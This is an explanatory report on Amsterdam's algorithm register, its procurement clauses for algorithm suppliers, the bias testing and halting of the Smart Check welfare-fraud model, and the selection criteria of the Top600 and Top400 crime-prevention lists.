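# Amsterdam's algorithm register, welfare-AI experiment and AI safety scene

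## How does Amsterdam disclose and buy its algorithms, and does disclosure work?

Amsterdam was one of the first two cities to open an algorithm register, a public website where a government describes the purpose, data, safeguards and human oversight of the algorithms it uses. The city uses algorithms for routine work such as checking parking payments. It has also used them for risk profiling, which selects people for extra checks or intervention based on recorded characteristics or past behaviour. Since about 2019, it has written its own contract terms for companies that sell it algorithms.

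Residents elect a city council every four years, most recently on 18 March 2026, according to the official notice of candidates, *Kandidatenlijsten verkiezing van de leden van de gemeenteraad van Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2026). The council appoints the aldermen, who answer to it and form the city's executive with the mayor. The executive formed in June 2026 has nine aldermen, six from Progressief Nederland (an alliance of the green and labour parties) and three from the liberal party D66 (Pascoe, 2026, *Amsterdam council to slash jobs, focus on “providing a service”*). Much of the argument over the city's algorithms is about whether civil servants, the executive or the council should decide on them.

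Two national affairs made Dutch cities cautious. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and the national government resigned over it in January 2021. The second affair concerned SyRI, a government system that linked personal data from several agencies to flag people for possible welfare or tax fraud. Civil-society groups, a trade union and two writers took the state to court, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the human right to private life. Secrecy was a large part of the case. The government had disclosed little about how SyRI worked, as the technology researchers Cath and Jansen (2021) point out in *Dutch Comfort*, and people can hardly contest a selection method they know nothing about.

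### The register

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched beta versions of their registers together on 28 September 2020, at a European conference on internet policy. Saidot, a Finnish AI transparency company, supplied them. Amsterdam began with three entries: automated parking control, software that sends residents' reports about public space to the right department, and a system for finding illegal holiday rentals. Ger Baron, then the city's chief technology officer, told Silicon Canals that the city had picked very visible uses that affected everyone, and that the register would eventually include every algorithm.

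Reports from the time show that Amsterdam launched its algorithm register in 2020, although Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026) dates it to 2019. The earlier date probably refers to the preparation, since Linda van de Fliert, the city's innovation officer, said at the time of the launch that work had begun at the end of the previous year.

The holiday-rental entry, for example, describes an algorithm that calculates how likely it is that a report of a home being illegally let to tourists is right. Enforcement staff use the result to decide which reports to take up first. Each entry has the same fields, which VentureBeat listed on the day of the launch: the datasets behind the model, how people use the prediction, how the city assessed bias and other risks, and the name, department and contact details of the person responsible. Visitors could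 also send feedback. Where possible, the city added a link to the code, or pseudo-code (a plain outline of the program's steps).

So a homeowner who gets an inspection can find out that a score exists and whom to call about it. But the entry describes only the system in general, so it doesn't show what score the address received or why.

On 1 January 2025 Amsterdam merged its register into the national one, which the Interior Ministry had opened in 2022. The move saved the city management costs and put all government bodies on one site. According to Digital Government, the national register held 675 algorithms on the day of the merger and more than 1,300 from over 500 organisations by April 2026, with a target of 1,600 for the year. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a study by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, found that Amsterdam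 had the most entries of the ten largest municipalities. It had 66, of which 46 described algorithms in active use. Utrecht had 41, The Hague 37 and Rotterdam 18, while Breda and Nijmegen had none.

These counts reflect how willing cities are to register algorithms more than how many they use. Rotterdam's audit office had identified at least 60 highly advanced and possibly risky algorithms in the city, more than three times the number the city had registered. Breda had registered none, although it had run data searches on poor neighbourhoods without a legal basis.

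Dutch law does not require government agencies to register their algorithms. State secretary Eddie van Marum told parliament in September 2025 that it was not yet the right time for a legal duty, in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). Officials had warned that legislation would slow things down and require costly supervision. Van Marum preferred common standards that an auditor can check, and asked the government's audit service to test how complete and accurate the existing entries are. National departments had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. Agencies may still leave out risk-selection algorithms, or parts of them, if fraudsters could use the information to adapt their behaviour, according to a letter in the papers of the Tweede Kamer, the lower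 house of parliament, but they must be able to justify the omission.

European law goes further but covers fewer systems. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, in an EU database. Entries on law enforcement go into a section closed to the public. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which for this group of uses would then apply by December 2027 at the latest. The duty to register also depends on how a system is classified, and Bagchi found that municipalities judge for themselves whether a system is high-risk and reach different results.

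### Contract terms for suppliers

When a city buys software, the supplier holds much of the information the city would need to publish about it. Amsterdam therefore drew up standard contract clauses that oblige suppliers to hand information over. NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems* separates three obligations, mainly to distinguish information the public needs from information a company may treat as a trade secret.

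| Obligation | What the supplier hands over | When |
|---|---|---|
| Technical transparency | The inner workings, such as source code | In an audit, or where an explanation requires it; always for open-source software |
| Procedural transparency | The system's purpose, how the supplier developed and applied it, the data used, and steps taken against bias | In every purchase |
| Explainability | The main factors behind an individual outcome, and what would have to change in the input for a different outcome | In every purchase where the system's results affect individual citizens |

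The explainability clause is the most demanding of these for a supplier, and it provides information that a register entry does not. If a system the city had bought flagged the homeowner above, the city would need enough information from the supplier to tell that person which facts counted most and which different facts would have changed the result. The person could then object and, if necessary, go to court.

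Sources give different start dates for the clauses. Naves (2023), in *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, gives 2018, while NGI says the city began bringing together lawyers, procurement experts, suppliers and developers in late 2019. The 2019 date is better for the text itself because it comes from an account of the drafting, whereas Naves mentions 2018 only in passing in the introduction to another document. The 2018 date may reflect a policy decision, since Baron and Van de Fliert told Silicon Canals that the city's digital agenda had already set conditions for buying algorithms.

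Amsterdam wanted the clauses to become a European standard and lobbied for this in 2020 with Helsinki, the Mozilla Foundation and others. Naves, a lawyer, then rewrote them. The originals assumed Dutch law, as Prinsen and Naves explained to other public buyers in *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems*. The new version therefore kept Amsterdam's conditions on data ownership, audits and transparency and took the rest from the draft AI Act: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. A full version covers high-risk systems and a light one covers everything else. Both are annexes to a contract, and matters such as payment, intellectual property and liability have to be covered elsewhere. The European Commission published the clauses for trial use in 2023, and an update followed on 5 March 2025.

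The procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell". He points to the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which requires the supplier to meet the levels and measures in two annexes, one blank and the other almost blank. A public buyer has to fill them in, refer to technical standards that may not exist yet, or let the bidders set their own requirements. He argues that only a few highly skilled buyers could complete the annexes well, and that they would hardly need the model clauses. The 2025 update changed little of this.

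The criticism is convincing for the accuracy clauses, which depend entirely on numbers that no model contract can supply in advance. It is weaker against the part that came from Amsterdam, the duty to state the leading factors in a result and the changes that would reverse it. That duty has content even before anyone fills in an annex, and the European draft keeps a version of it by requiring the supplier to help explain, on first request, how the system reached a particular outcome. Sanchez-Graells objects that this explanation may be too technical for an ordinary person to follow. That again depends on the buyer, and Amsterdam, which has its own data scientists and digital-ethics staff, is better placed than most towns to insist on an explanation people can understand.

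### The dispute over registers

Within a month of the launch, the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the two registers in an editorial letter. He saw AI as a utility that can help run a complicated city, and thought the registers would make it a normal one that residents could watch and thereby influence. He also thought the mere possibility of someone looking would improve decisions about what to do with AI, so oversight did not have to be constant to work.

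Cath and Jansen responded by calling the registers "ethics theater", after security theater, which means visible measures that make people feel safe without protecting them. The two registers then held eight entries in total, all voluntary, and left out welfare and law enforcement, where algorithms had done the most harm. Amsterdam's parking entry covered only the city's own scanning cars, and its crowd-monitoring entry omitted police trials of facial recognition in the same area. Between January and August 2021, two entries disappeared from the homepage without explanation. More fundamentally, Cath and Jansen objected that registering a system after deciding to use it skips the question of whether the city should use it at all, and that a public list can make that question look settled.

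Cath and Jansen thought it unlikely that the most sensitive uses would ever appear, but Amsterdam later registered Smart Check, its model for selecting welfare applications for investigation. They also described the first entries as largely uncontentious, although one was for a system that estimates whether a resident is breaking the rules on letting a home. Bagchi found an entry for the city's programme for young people at risk of offending that does not make clear what kind of algorithm the programme involved. Coverage has improved a great deal since 2021, but an entry can still contain too little information to be useful.

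Floridi and his critics lacked evidence from people who make or consult registers. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 of them across the Netherlands and analysed 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked in public bodies that fill registers, and others in the oversight authorities and civil-society watchdogs that are supposed to read them. She calls registers "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". Public bodies did disclose selectively, and watchdogs and regulators did not find the registers useful. But she also found signs that having to describe an algorithm may push an organisation to use it more responsibly.

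City staff have said much the same. Baron expected in 2020 that publication would force "a certain level of hygiene" on the city's code, and Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital-rights team, said in 2026 that openness pushes an organisation to stay critical of itself. These are opinions from people with a stake in the register, and Nieuwenhuizen's interviews also record what people believe happens. A disciplining effect is plausible, but nobody has yet tested for it by comparing the quality of registered and unregistered algorithms.

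In 2023 the local audit office examined the framework of rules and checks that Amsterdam had built around its algorithms since 2020, and how it worked for three of them. The framework paid sufficient attention to 49 of 61 relevant risks, a result the executive quoted with satisfaction in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023). That figure rates only the written rules, and the audit office's recommendations suggest that practice was weaker. The auditors said the city should settle on one definition of an algorithm, get a better view of which ones it has, add missing entries to the register, remove obstacles to privacy compliance and tell citizens personally when it uses their data. They also wanted the executive itself to make decisions about fairness, and to discuss with the council how much certainty about bias is enough.

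The executive accepted all five recommendations within a week. It promised that high-risk algorithms would come to it for approval, and that by the end of 2024 it would have worked out how to inform people individually about each algorithm. It rejected any ban on algorithms as undesirable and unnecessary. The approval step partly answers Cath and Jansen, since it gives the executive a chance to refuse an algorithm, but it came from an outside audit rather than from the register.

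For a Bits of Freedom study, Bagchi sent freedom-of-information requests to the ten largest municipalities. The requests were for impact assessments, in which a government sets out an algorithm's risks and legal basis, for all fraud-detection and risk-profiling algorithms in welfare and enforcement since January 2022. The law allows four weeks for a decision, or six with an extension. Amsterdam was three to four months late, but it voluntarily disclosed relevant algorithms that the request had not covered. Amsterdam and Utrecht released by far the most assessments. Bagchi could analyse eleven algorithms from only four cities.

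The Amsterdam papers revealed a weak legal basis for two of the city's welfare projects. For Smart Check, the city relied on a general power to investigate whether people are entitled to welfare. The more striking case is DIAfragma, which reused residents' data, collected for other purposes, to find people who might qualify for income support. In the minutes of an internal ethics session, officials wrote that they were giving up a little privacy for the sake of people's livelihoods, that they were still looking for the legal basis, and that they were ahead of the legislator. Bagchi calls this knowingly breaking the law. No court has ruled on it, but the officials' own words support her reading.

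Most of the study's criticism falls on cities that released many documents, and very little on The Hague, which had sent nothing by the time Bagchi wrote, so comparisons between cities need some caution. Still, it took a formal request and months of waiting to obtain the DIAfragma passage, which no reader of the register would have found. Bagchi recommends making registration compulsory and routinely publishing the impact assessments. Publishing the assessments seems more valuable, because a city has to write down in them why it thinks it is allowed to do something.

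### The digital-rights agenda after the 2026 election

Amsterdam presents the register as part of a broader commitment. In November 2018 it founded the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights with Barcelona and New York, whose declaration covers privacy and the transparency, accountability and non-discrimination of algorithms. City departments work through a set of quality criteria on privacy, security and the use of algorithms, starting with whether the city should want the system at all. Project teams also use an "ethische bijsluiter", an information sheet named after the leaflet in a box of medicine. The DIAfragma minutes came from a session held under this procedure. It led officials to state the problem frankly, and they added that the trade-off needed a political decision as well as an official one, but this did not provide the missing legal basis.

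Since 20 January 2026, when the executive adopted Gemeente Amsterdam's *Meerjarenstrategie Digitale Autonomie 2026* (2026), the agenda has also covered dependence on foreign technology companies. The council had voted unanimously for more digital independence in March 2024. The city runs its office software and main cloud platform on Microsoft and uses about 1,300 separate online applications from other suppliers. It wants to map its critical data and finish a first round of pilots by 2027. By 2030, at least 30% of cloud storage and applications should come from Dutch or European suppliers, and all critical processes should run on those suppliers' platforms. By 2035, all sensitive data about residents should be on those platforms or on the city's own premises. Open-source software connects the strategy to disclosure, because outsiders can inspect it for errors or unlawful functions. The planners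 concede that dependence on Microsoft may rise temporarily and that the whole plan depends on funding from the next executive.

That executive has been vague so far. In its coalition agreement of June 2026, it says it wants to make Amsterdam a pioneer in responsible technology, but Commons Network complained in *Amsterdam, be explicit about technology* (2026) that the agreement does not explain how the city will become digitally independent. On AI, the executive promises that the city will learn more about the technology and about where it can and wants to use it.

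Three council members found this too weak. Their amendment for the meeting of 10 June, *Wees transparant over AI* (Bakker, Krom and Krijger, 2026), proposed that the city use AI only where the social benefits are clear and measurable and there are no risks to privacy or information security. Before starting or supporting any AI project, the city would have to disclose the expected effects on energy, water, raw materials, privacy, human rights and jobs. Disclosure would then have come before a decision, which is when Cath and Jansen had wanted the debate to happen. Requiring no privacy risk at all would probably have ruled out most systems that handle personal data. The published text records no vote, so the amendment should not be read as city policy.

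A more certain part of the new programme is a reorganisation that will cut the equivalent of 2,500 full-time jobs by 2031. Pascoe reports that the cuts will fall mainly on better-paid posts in policy, management, communication, research and advice. The people who write impact assessments and run ethics sessions presumably hold such posts.

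## Why did Amsterdam stop its Smart Check welfare algorithm?

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check in November 2023 because, after a trial on real welfare applicants, the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. By then staff had put it through bias tests, a privacy assessment, a human-rights assessment and the city's ethics procedure.

Much of the evidence comes from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that had already examined welfare algorithms in other European countries. In early 2023 the reporters asked the city for its code and documents, and the city handed them over at once. Privacy law barred it from sharing records of individual applicants, so the reporters wrote their own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this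 arrangement. The reporters had to place some trust in the city's totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, although the reporters saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers.

### How the model worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to the enforcement department. Investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or, in some cases, visit the applicant's home unannounced. Payments can be delayed during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, cited in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

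The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first decision, whether an application needs a closer look. It wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 residents spared from debt collection.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input. Each curve shows how much a value adds to or subtracts from the score, so staff can see which facts raised it. The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 got the label "investigation-worthy".

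When Smart Check flagged an application, an enforcement officer first checked whether the flag was justified, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's Algorithm Register. If it was, a colleague investigated, and a third employee, from the income department, decided the application. Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged.

### What the training data contained

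The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The city consulted the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, whose head, Sennay Ghebreab, warned that such records contain old biases. If caseworkers had misjudged people from one ethnic group more often, the model could wrongly learn that the group commits more fraud. Leaving out ethnicity does not prevent this when other inputs correlate with ethnicity.

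The label was unreliable too. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that city staff admitted that deciding what counted as worth investigating involved subjective interpretation. This affects the fairness tests as well as the training, because a flag counts as wrong only if a human investigator disagrees with it. An investigator who is quicker to suspect foreigners will confirm more of the flags against them, and the model will then look fairer to foreigners than it is.

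The training cases also looked very different from ordinary applications. More than half of them were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. If a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of being investigation-worthy in a population where half of the cases were, the same score would mean a chance of about 9% in a population where only 7% were, all else being equal. A threshold that looks sensible on the training data can therefore flag far too many people in daily use.

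### Three measures of the same errors

Officials chose to measure fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by everyone in that group, because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the first version of the model show how much this choice mattered.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
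|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Not investigation-worthy | 530 | 403 |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the city's measure, with 177 wrong flags per 1,000 against 137 for Dutch applicants. The gap was wider in the false positive rate, the proportion of people flagged among those who should not have been, at 44% (177 of 403) against 26% (137 of 530). But the false discovery rate, the proportion of flags that were wrong, was higher for Dutch applicants, at about 40% against a third for non-Dutch applicants. Someone who wanted a flag to be equally likely to be right for both groups would conclude that the model treated Dutch applicants worse.

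The disagreement arises because about 60% of the non-Dutch group were labelled investigation-worthy, compared with about 47% of the Dutch group. These figures come from dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate, which gives the proportion who were not investigation-worthy (40% of the non-Dutch and 53% of the Dutch).

Wrong flags as a share of the group can be calculated in two ways:

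false positive rate × share not investigation-worthy = false discovery rate × share flagged

If both groups had the same false positive rate and the same false discovery rate, the model would have to flag them at different rates, because 53% and 40% differ. A model that makes any wrong flags therefore cannot equalise all three. It also cannot equalise both the false positive rate and the city's own measure, the false positive share. If Amsterdam had equalised false positive shares on these figures, then among applicants who had done nothing to justify a flag, non-Dutch applicants would still have been about 31% more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants.

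Full equality on every measure is mathematically impossible, but several measures can improve at once, particularly from a starting point as uneven as this one. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. Suppose the Dutch figures stayed the same and a revised model flagged 400 non-Dutch applicants per 1,000, 150 of them wrongly. For non-Dutch applicants, the false positive share would be 15%, the false positive rate 37% and the false discovery rate 37.5%. The gap with the Dutch would shrink on all three measures and on the share flagged, but there would be about 100 fewer justified flags among the non-Dutch.

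It is unclear which applicants these figures describe. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the training and test data, a later test on applications from 2021–22, and the live pilot, but says only that these numbers come from the original model. The ratio between 17.7% and 13.7% fits the 30% gap it reports for the 2021–22 test, but the investigation-worthy shares of 47% and 60% look more like the training data than ordinary applicants. The figures are useful for comparing the measures but unreliable for estimating how many welfare applicants make mistakes.

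### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications submitted between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

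The developers also tested the caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. Unlike the model, the caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to those involving people with a Western nationality and less to those involving people with a non-Western nationality. They did the reverse for cases that had not merited investigation. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and meriting investigation, so the model was less likely to rely on inputs that correlated with nationality.

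By the city's measure, the correction eliminated the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality, and men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as did the disadvantage of full-time parents. A spokesperson later confirmed that the bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

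Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that a developer can require a model to select equal numbers of men and women, but that there are countless ways to meet this condition, and many have little to do with the reason for wanting equality. In Amsterdam, for example, nobody had decided that parents should carry more of the burden, but the journalists noticed that they did.

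### Objections before the pilot

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed it. City staff presented the model to the council in late 2021, and its members were still not persuaded after two more meetings. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop.

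They mainly argued that processing everyone's personal data to find fraud was excessive when, by their account, only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure is plausible. If caseworkers flag 7% of people and more than half of the investigations find nothing, the investigations find something on at most about 3.5% of people. The members also objected to using year of birth as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control.

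The city's account, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), calls the Participation Council's input valuable. The developers removed age and other variables in response, but they did not act on the advice to stop, and the council ceased to exist in 2024. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. But the proportionality argument does not depend on emotion, and changing the variables could not have answered it.

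Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who had advised the city informally for nearly two years, raised a different objection after seeing the plans in February 2023. He wrote to officials that reweighting by nationality might equalise the averages but still leave women with a migration background worse off. If the city corrected for that, migrant women in certain postcodes might still be disadvantaged. The same problem could recur in ever smaller groups, where bias is harder to detect. He also doubted that a government should use people's past behaviour to judge what they will do next.

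The first part of this is a limit on what any bias test can show. It also applies to caseworkers, whose decisions vary across the same small groups. His doubt about judging people on past data is a matter of principle, so better statistics would not remove it.

The city council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, said the council was "being informed" when it should have had a debate about profiling.

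### The live pilot

Sources give different dates for the pilot. The register entry gives April to July 2023, Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. They may be describing different phases. The Pulitzer Center story says the pilot started with a limited set of applications that a human reviewed at the same time. Lighthouse Reports says that from June the model screened every incoming application and fully replaced the old procedure. In all, the model scored nearly 1,600 applications.

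Bias had returned, mostly in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

With so few applications, some of this may be chance. Lighthouse Reports gives no significance test. As an illustration, suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher risk for women would then mean 98 women wrongly flagged, against 80 men. A gap at least that large would turn up about 15% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex. The gap would pass the usual 5% significance test only if the model had wrongly flagged around 18% of the men or more. So the result for women is weak evidence of bias, but the sample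 is also too small to rule out discrimination. Lighthouse Reports calls the gap by nationality substantial but gives no percentage.

The two accounts differ more sharply on how well the model worked. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved one. They cannot both be right about the false positives, because if the model flagged more people and was correct about as often as before, it must have produced more wrong flags.

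Lighthouse Reports is more convincing here because it had the pilot's totals for each group and explains its method, whereas the city's summary gives no numbers. One would also expect too many flags from a threshold set on training data in which half the cases were worth investigating. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but the change in the direction of the bias would still have been unexplained. Once the model had replaced the old procedure, there were no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare it with, so any claim of improvement, including the city's, is hard to check.

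### The decision to stop

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In early November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that it inevitably risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify that risk.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The city had required that Smart Check not cause unintended discrimination, and he could not be certain that it met this condition. A few months later he told the council that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that turned out to contain "enormous bias". The council's social affairs committee received the final evaluation in February 2024, and on 17 April the council members agreed with his decision. *The Limits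 of Ethical AI* says the project ended in autumn 2024, which is probably a mistake for 2023.

Groot Wassink's standard was very demanding. No test on 1,600 applications with dozens of possible subgroups could have given him certainty, and the caseworkers would not have met his standard either. In a letter to the audit office dated 10 October 2023, weeks before the halt, Gemeente Amsterdam's executive agreed that bias was just as hard to detect in human decisions as in an algorithm, if not harder, and added that a well-designed algorithm could be more objective than staff. De Zwart's point about usefulness was a better reason to stop, because without a clear gain in accuracy there was little to justify the risk.

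Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was uneasy about the outcome. Stopping was "a decision to go back to the analog process", he said, and the city's own analysis had found bias in that process. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

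Berkers and Chen are right that ending the pilot left the existing bias in place, but that doesn't mean the city should have kept the model. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged the same groups more often and had not proved more accurate. Their criticism applies better to what the city did afterwards. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

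*Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) examines Smart Check alongside a similar system in Rotterdam. Dutch administrative law requires the government to give reasons, take due care and avoid prejudice, but these principles are too general to determine which inputs a model may use or which fairness measure it should meet. The paper proposes that panels of experts and other members of society publish reasoned opinions on individual cases, which others could then build on. Two of its authors run Algorithm Audit, which already issues such opinions, so they have an interest in the idea. Under the proposal, someone would at least have had to defend the choice of the false positive share in public. The local audit office saw the decision whether to use such an algorithm as political, a view Bagchi traces to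 its findings on Smart Check.

The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The total is uncertain because existing teams did much of the work. IJmker wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person. Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would no longer use AI at all to evaluate welfare applications.

De Zwart would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Amsterdam's DIAfragma project attempted something similar, but its weak legal basis shows that the city might lack the right to use the data even when it aims to help people.

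The register entry for Smart Check, last changed on 10 September 2025, correctly marks the model as out of use. But it still describes the pilot in the present tense and repeats the city's claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics, judges applications better than staff do, and leads to fewer unnecessary investigations. It omits the pilot's results and the reason the city stopped.

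## How were people put on the Top600 and Top400 crime lists, and with what effect?

Amsterdam selected most people for its Top600 and Top400 lists by fixed criteria, such as how many times the police had arrested them. The one known exception was an intake in July 2016, when a statistical tool built by the police helped choose 125 young people for the Top400. The city's Action Centre for Safety and Care ran both programmes with about 40 partners, including the police, prosecutors, probation services and youth-care agencies.

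### Top600

Top600 began in February 2011, after a series of violent robberies. It targeted repeat offenders of any age who committed "high-impact crimes", including burglary, robbery, serious assault and killing. *De effectiviteit van de Top600-aanpak* (Beijersbergen, Tollenaar and colleagues, 2023), a study by the justice ministry's research centre WODC, describes how the selection worked between 2012 and 2015.

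The police first searched their regional records. A person needed at least one arrest for a high-impact crime in the past five years, an appearance before a prosecutor or examining magistrate for such a crime in the same period, and a suspicion of one in the past two years. The person also had to meet one of these conditions within five years:

- three arrests for high-impact crimes
- three appearances before a prosecutor or magistrate for such crimes
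- 33 police records as a suspect
- 38 general police reports or alerts

Prosecutors then checked national records. People aged 21 or over qualified if they had three criminal cases in five years, at least one of them for a high-impact crime, and at least one sentence of detention or community service. People under 21 qualified with one high-impact case and such a sentence in that case. In 2019 the city added a separate route for drug and violent crime.

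The selection did not involve statistical prediction. The first set of criteria matched almost 1,200 people, so the city tightened them to shorten the list. Whether someone meets the condition of 38 reports or alerts depends partly on how closely the police watch them.

People left the list when they no longer met the criteria, unless they had recently spent a long time in detention. By the end of 2020, those in the WODC study had spent an average of three years and four months in the programme.

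### Top400

Top400 followed in late 2015, for people aged 12 to 23. The parties governing the city from 2014 had wanted to expand Top600 to a Top1000, but the agencies involved said there were not enough serious offenders to fill it, so the city made a second list instead. It asked its districts to name their ten worst troublemakers, and analysts looked for what these young people's police and care records had in common. They also used criminological research and experience with Top600.

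Mayor Femke Halsema set out the criteria for the Top400 in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Recente media-aandacht voor de Top400-aanpak* (2022), a letter to the city council. A young person needed at least two arrests, one of them for a high-impact crime, and three signs of concern. The possible signs included truancy, a first arrest between the ages of 12 and 14, a court-ordered measure and membership of a youth group that the authorities had prioritised.

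Other descriptions set a lower threshold. *Top400*, a 2022 report by Fieke Jansen for the Public Interest Litigation Project (PILP), reproduces criteria from the city's website in 2021. One arrest for a high-impact crime was then enough if three signs of concern were present, and being a victim or witness of domestic violence counted as a sign. A second route required one arrest and other police contacts, which could include police contacts with people close to the young person. Halsema wrote that the criteria had always required two arrests, but confirmed in the same letter that one was enough in the 2016 trial.

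People stayed on the Top400 for at least two years, and for two years and one month on average. Analysts, case managers and the staff who compile the files can all reverse a selection, according to *Person-centred approach*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register. Top600 case managers told the WODC that in practice they could hardly even discuss an exception.

### What happened to people on the lists

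A person selected for Top600 received a letter, as did the parents of minors. Staff gathered information from the partners about the person's police record, housing, money, education, social network and mental health. One of 14 core organisations supplied a case manager, who drew up a plan with the others involved and, if possible, the person. Top400 used the same model.

The plan could include debt relief, work, treatment or housing, but also close police attention and rapid punishment. Welfare officials and probation services gave people on the Top600 priority, and prosecutors brought their appeals to court faster. From 2017, case managers could request up to €1,000 per person for things such as a bicycle or a mattress.

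For Top400, case managers could also ask street coaches, who deal with youth nuisance for the city, to watch a particular person. A coach might report that someone was outside during school hours or had an expensive new scooter but no official income. Schools had to report absences. Care agencies checked whether younger siblings needed help, and the public health service could screen parents if it suspected mental-health problems.

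### ProKid and ProKid+

The police developed ProKid with Radboud University and the research institute Praktikon. Wientjes, Delsing and colleagues (*Identifying potential offenders on the basis of police records*, 2017) built it from police data on 31,769 adolescents in two regions. They used logistic regression to estimate the probability that the police would later register a young person as a suspect. Logistic regression gives each recorded characteristic a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability.

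They then tested the tool on 39,977 young people who had been in contact with the Amsterdam police in 2011. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.83 to 0.84 for violent offences and 0.82 to 0.83 for property offences. An AUC of 0.83 means that a randomly chosen future suspect has a higher score than another randomly chosen young person 83% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were random.

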